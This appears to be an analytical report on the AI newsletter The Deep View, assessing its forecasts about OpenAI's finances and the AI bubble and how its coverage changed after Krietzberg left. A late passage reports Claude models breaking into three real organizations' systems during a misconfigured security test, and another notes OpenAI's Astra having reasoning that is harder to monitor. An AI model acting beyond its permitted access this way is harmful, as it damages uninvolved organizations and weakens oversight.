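OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in October 2024, according to the business school IMD. Google responded much as Yu had expected, by using AI itself. The search-marketing agency Seer Interactive found that people clicked on fewer results throughout 2025 as Google's AI summaries spread, and that clicks began to recover in 2026. By then critics were worrying about Google's power over other websites. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* was about Google answering questions directly instead of giving links, a change that would matter much less if people had stopped using Google.

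The forecast seems to have held up, but Yu's measure is a poor test of it. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question and reads the answer there may never visit another website. Google could therefore keep 90% of referrals while losing many of the questions people used to ask it.

### OpenAI's losses and the "bubble"

*OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year*, published on 25 July 2024, proved almost exactly right. The estimate came from Efrati's *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year*, an article in The Information, and Krietzberg's headline made it sound more certain. Krietzberg listed costs of about $4 billion for servers, up to $3 billion for training models and $1.5 billion for staff, against annualized revenue of $3.4 billion. Within months, OpenAI was telling potential investors to expect a $5 billion loss on revenue of about $3.7 billion, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI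 Is Putting Profits First*.

Krietzberg himself added the conclusion, "Bubble, burst." He doubted that investors would keep paying for a distant hope of AGI. The next day he wrote that AI companies could not run multibillion-dollar losses for much longer, and called generative AI "a high-cost solution to a nonexistent problem". He acknowledged that he might be "wildly wrong", and he was, about both the timing and the demand.

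OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter highly critical of the industry. It also cites reports that OpenAI was on track for $40 billion in annualized revenue by mid-August 2026 and that Anthropic had reached $65 billion in May. In July 2024, Krietzberg had put Anthropic's figure at $800 million. Annualized revenue scales up a short period's revenue to a full year, so it can overstate what a company will earn, but customers clearly want the product.

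The headline of 2 April 2025 used the phrase "don't call it a bubble" ironically, and Krietzberg ended the article by writing, "What there is, is a very large bubble." OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. He noted that Verizon and AT&T were each worth about $200 billion and each had revenue of more than $120 billion, while OpenAI's revenue was about $4 billion. SoftBank, which had promised most of the money, planned to borrow its first $10 billion.

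He also doubted OpenAI's forecast that it would burn through $44 billion by 2028 and make a profit in 2029, and he was right to. OpenAI later raised its forecast to $115 billion through 2029 (Muppidi, *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029*). It expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 alone, with profits by 2030 (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). The bank HSBC was less hopeful, projecting that OpenAI would need new capital beyond 2030 even if many more of its users started paying (Fortune, 2025).

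Krietzberg wrote in the same article, "There is no moat," meaning OpenAI had no lasting protection from competitors. Anthropic's growth suggests he was right. He also wrote, "There is no GPT-5," but OpenAI released GPT-5 four months later.

Investors have not lost patience. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's valuation rose to $500 billion in October 2025. It reached $852 billion in 2026, when the company raised another $122 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2026). Fast Company Middle East's *What OpenAI's $110 billion funding round says about the AI bubble* took investors' enthusiasm as a sign that the industry was probably safe for now. But investors are also enthusiastic, and prices high, during a bubble.

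Krietzberg's claim that there is a bubble remains unsettled, because it depends on whether AI companies will eventually earn enough to justify those prices. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a hopeful case in which each model earns back more than it cost, but the company still loses money each year because it is paying for a bigger successor. Epoch warns against taking chief executives' word for this. Gizmodo argues for doubt because OpenAI's losses are growing along with its revenue, and it has pledged about $1 trillion for data centers. Krietzberg's use of "burst" was at best far too early, since OpenAI's valuation has risen more than tenfold from the $80 billion he reported that day.

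## How has the newsletter changed since Krietzberg left?

Since Krietzberg left in May 2025, The Deep View has moved toward serving business readers. It still criticizes AI companies, and its headlines are only slightly less critical than his were. The clearest change is in its closing comments, which Krietzberg often used to question AI companies' motives or claims. His successors more often use them to explain what the news means for businesses that use AI.

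### From Krietzberg to Hiner

Krietzberg's last known byline at the newsletter is on the issue of 6 May 2025, about IBM's attempt to win the market for business AI. From the next day, The Deep View listed its issues under its own name. It is unclear why he left. He later joined Puck, where he writes The Hidden Layer, a twice-weekly newsletter on AI, as Roush reported in *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence*. Puck promotes him as the "powerhouse journalist behind The Deep View" and says he covers the business of AI, including dealmaking. His own work has therefore moved toward business too, so an interest in business doesn't necessarily mean less scepticism.

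Hiner's appointment became public on 15 December 2025. In its announcement, The Deep View said it covered AI for "business leaders, developers, and the broader tech ecosystem". Kojok said he wanted to build "the next great media brand" and praised Hiner's ability to "cut through noise". Hiner said the future of media lay in engaging specific audiences rather than reaching everyone. *Hiner departs ZDNet to become editor in chief of The Deep View* (Roush, 2025) also quotes his promise to cut through "noise, hype, and buzzwords" for the people shaping AI and those living through it.

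A newsletter can both serve business readers and cut through hype, since a manager choosing software needs to know which claims are false. But a manager may find a story about security budgets more useful than one about data workers in Kenya. Unlike Krietzberg, neither Kojok nor Hiner gave a rule for testing claims.

The newsletter's writers are now Nat Rubio-Licht, Sabrina Ortiz, Hiner, Kojok and an unnamed "crew", according to the credits at the end of each issue in the summer of 2026. Some stories in the emails carry a writer's name, though the archive credits the whole issue to the newsletter. Kojok's inclusion is unusual because he runs a company that depends on advertising, and many newsrooms keep advertising sales staff separate from writers. The credits don't show what he writes, and he may be listed as a courtesy because he is the founder.

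### Headlines before and after

The table compares twelve consecutive issues from Krietzberg's last weeks with twelve from the summer of 2026, both as listed by The Deep View. Each headline belongs to the first row that fits it.

| Type of headline | 18 April to 2 May 2025 | 29 July to 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent sponsorship: a Saturday issue under the newsletter's own name, with a business pitch and no news | 1 | 1 |
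| Business or product advice: tells a company or its customers what to do | 0 | 1 |
| Criticism or risk: names or clearly implies a fault, harm or danger | 7 | 5 |
| Neutral news, or anything else | 4 | 5 |

A gap of two headlines is too small to mean much, and some of the classifications are debatable. "New tech is coming to tackle the AI slop crisis" counts as critical because it mentions a harm, but the story may well be hopeful. "3 ways Google can fix what ails Gemini" counts as advice, though it also mentions a fault. "A reminder of the motivations that drive AI companies" only implies a criticism.

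The subjects of the critical headlines changed more than their number did. In 2025 they included companies' motives, a chatbot that flattered its users, and water. In 2026, three of the five were about security: breaches involving Meta and Anthropic, and a dangerous OpenAI model.

Any softening may also have started before Hiner arrived. Of the twelve headlines The Deep View published between 14 and 27 October 2025, only two were critical by the same rule, and five announced deals or partnerships between companies such as AMD and Oracle.

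Samples this small can't establish a trend. AI companies disclosed several security breaches in the summer of 2026, and any editor would have covered them. A headline also usually describes only one of an issue's main stories and doesn't show how well the writer checked it.

### Between the two editors

The Deep View continued to publish criticism of the AI industry after Krietzberg left. *The AI companion takeover*, published on 14 May 2025, attacked companion apps, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. It called them "designed dependency machines", argued that their makers profit from loneliness, and suggested that a Minnesota proposal to ban minors from recreational chatbots might not go too far.

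However, the story was poorly checked. It opened with a man in Milan who lost his AI girlfriend "three months ago" because of an Italian government ban, but then dated the ban to February 2023, more than two years earlier. Its most memorable quotation came from an unnamed "Italian regulator". It included no response from Replika, the app that Italy had banned. The issue was signed "The Deep View Crew", so readers couldn't tell who was responsible for it.

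A day earlier, the newsletter had run a story headlined "Duolingo and Klarna's 'AI-first' bet backfires", about two companies that had relied heavily on AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that AI did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Its chief executive now planned to hire people again so that customers could always speak to a person. Duolingo, the language-learning app, faced a wave of complaints on TikTok. The Deep View concluded that companies that adopt AI too quickly can lose customers' trust, even if the technology cuts costs.

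The headline fits Klarna better than Duolingo. The same story said Duolingo had raised its sales forecast and its shares were near a record high, so the bet had lost it goodwill but apparently not money. Still, the newsletter noticed a retreat early. Eleven days later, Ivanova (2025) reported that Duolingo's chief executive had softened his position and said the company was "continuing to hire". The newsletter's story was already written largely from a company's point of view. It gave most space to customers and brand image, and mentioned the contractors who may have lost work only as a complaint from critics.

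On 27 October 2025, The Deep View's *Thousands call for superintelligence guardrails* covered a Future of Life Institute petition that more than 45,000 people had signed, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The word "guardrails" was too mild for the petition, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The story mentioned a prohibition but misstated the first condition and left out the second.

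The only person interviewed for the story was the institute's communications director, and the polling figures also came from the institute. Krietzberg's interview with Colson about SB 1047 had the same weakness.

The newsletter warned in its closing comment that the cost of computing power was concentrating control of AI in a few companies, a worry Krietzberg might have shared. But it also described superintelligence as "a natural consequence" of AGI, whereas Krietzberg had written in 2024 that there was no evidence superintelligence would ever be possible. By the autumn of 2025, then, the newsletter was still critical of the companies but had become more willing to accept their predictions about the technology.

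### Free speech and an OpenAI exclusive

On 30 July 2026, The Deep View published *Why the First Amendment should protect AI speech*, which presented an argument by Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Branum argued that it protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, so it should cover what a chatbot tells its user. She also argued that developers and users both make choices that shape a chatbot's answers. She warned that if courts denied protection, the government could influence what people learn from the many services that now use AI.

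The newsletter called this argument "sound" given the consequences of regulation, but quoted nobody who disagreed. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) rejects the argument's main premise. It argues that AI outputs are not speech because the models have no intentions, and that users therefore can't claim a First Amendment right to receive them. Bad consequences of regulation might be a reason to protect AI outputs anyway, but they don't show that the outputs are speech.

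The story also went too far in suggesting that the government could not regulate a chatbot's false answers because being wrong is not illegal. American law punishes some falsehoods, including defamation and fraud. The closing comment was better. It left open the question of whether a company that supplies an AI agent should be liable if a criminal uses the agent to break into a bank.

The same issue included an exclusive report that OpenAI had used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to run the post-training of a smaller model, Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Sol set up the run, monitored it, fixed technical problems and ran tests. An OpenAI research lead said this was not work the company could give to an intern.

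OpenAI had promised an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and the newsletter wrote that in this respect the company had "already blown past its goal". The story did say that Sol was not building its own successor. But it quoted only OpenAI employees and gave no figures for how often people had to step in, so although OpenAI's account may be accurate, readers could not judge it from the story. The closing comment still called the result "another stunning example" of how quickly models had improved.

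### Two stories about dangerous models

On 3 August 2026, The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* reported that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. They were also told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected. They got into real systems through weak passwords and access points that required no login. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test records after a similar breach by OpenAI's models.

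The newsletter's main lesson was that businesses have poor security and need to put more effort into it. It mentioned new security products from Microsoft and Cisco and an IBM estimate that an AI-enabled breach costs $6 million on average. This advice is useful for a company's security team, but it moves attention away from Anthropic and Irregular, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. The story reported the mistake and Anthropic's plans to prevent another, though the closing comment did not discuss who should be held accountable for it. The only outside expert quoted, from Info-Tech Research Group, also talked about how unprepared most organizations are.

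Two details are also doubtful. The newsletter wrote that none of the organizations had detected the breach, but the headline of Chan's (2026) *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* puts the number that failed to notice at two, which implies that the third did notice. The newsletter also used the case to warn about what "mid-range models" can do, although it had described the models involved as Anthropic's flagships.

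A week later, Rubio-Licht was much harder on OpenAI in *OpenAI is cleaning up a risk it helped create*, which covered the company's announcement that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra. By OpenAI's definition, a model with such capabilities could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it was restricting Astra's network access, monitoring it for risky actions and pausing internal work that did not meet the new security rules.

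Rubio-Licht told readers to "hold our applause", because these precautions were simply OpenAI's duty, and called the company's restraint "about as noble as not handing a toddler a loaded gun". Rubio-Licht also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic both want to be the gatekeepers of dangerous technology, and that one of them might eventually slip. The piece directly criticizes two of the industry's most powerful companies, but it accepts OpenAI's assessment of its own model and cites no outside expert on whether the danger was as great as announced.

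In another story in that issue, Rubio-Licht wrote about Poetiq, a start-up whose founders left Google DeepMind to work on AI that improves itself. Poetiq's software sits outside existing language models and improves their performance on particular tasks. The founders hope this work will lead to superintelligence, but Rubio-Licht argued that superintelligence may not be necessary if narrow tools can give a business exactly the ability it needs. This sceptical argument also serves as advice to buyers. However, Rubio-Licht accepted the company's description of its new product, Augur, which helps businesses choose between models, without citing any customer or independent test.

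The issue also promoted a podcast episode titled "Why LLMs are reaching their limits and what's next". The guest was the chief executive of Pathway, which is developing an alternative to today's LLMs and stands to gain if people believe that LLMs are reaching their limits. Krietzberg had also written about the limits of LLMs, but he had drawn on academic studies.

### Business readers and hype

By 2026, much of the newsletter's scepticism was about whether AI was worth the money. In the spring, its home page carried headlines about doubtful returns on AI investment and a study that found AI led people to work more. It also had "Lessons from 587 C-suite AI meetings" and a story about AI skills in jobs paying $100,000. These subjects suit readers who buy AI or manage people who use it. The page still covered ethics, with stories about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its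 models and a coalition demanding a "pro-human" agreement on AI.

Hiner's promise to cut through hype looks weakest in the newsletter's product coverage. In the First Amendment issue, The Deep View also reported that Google had added dictation to its Gemini app, in competition with Wispr Flow. The writer said they couldn't imagine life without Wispr Flow and avoided quiet libraries because they couldn't dictate there. The enthusiasm may be sincere, but the story didn't mention that Wispr Flow had been the subject of an apparently sponsored Saturday issue nine months earlier.

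On 4 September 2026, The Deep View published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is here. Is the world ready?*. The issue reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's previous model, an unwelcome finding, and included the chief scientist's explanation. It also quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that it was reasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". Krietzberg had devoted an issue to the lack of any agreed definition of AGI, but this one did not address what Brockman meant by the term. The closing comment said that Astra was best suited to organizations' most critical tasks and that this made safety vital.

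Hiner looked more closely at Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. Both companies said the platform would stay open to everyone. Hiner thought they meant it, but noted that Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia in late 2025 to avoid giving one investor too much influence. He warned that Nvidia's commercial interests might gradually lead the platform to neglect what developers need. Krietzberg had made a similar argument about Nvidia's motives in May 2025, though he was less willing to assume the company was sincere.

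A note in the September issue also disclosed that IFA, a consumer electronics fair in Berlin, had paid for Ortiz's trip there, and said that the newsletter's coverage is "editorially independent from the companies we cover". The note appeared directly below Ortiz's favorable story about Nvidia products shown at the fair.
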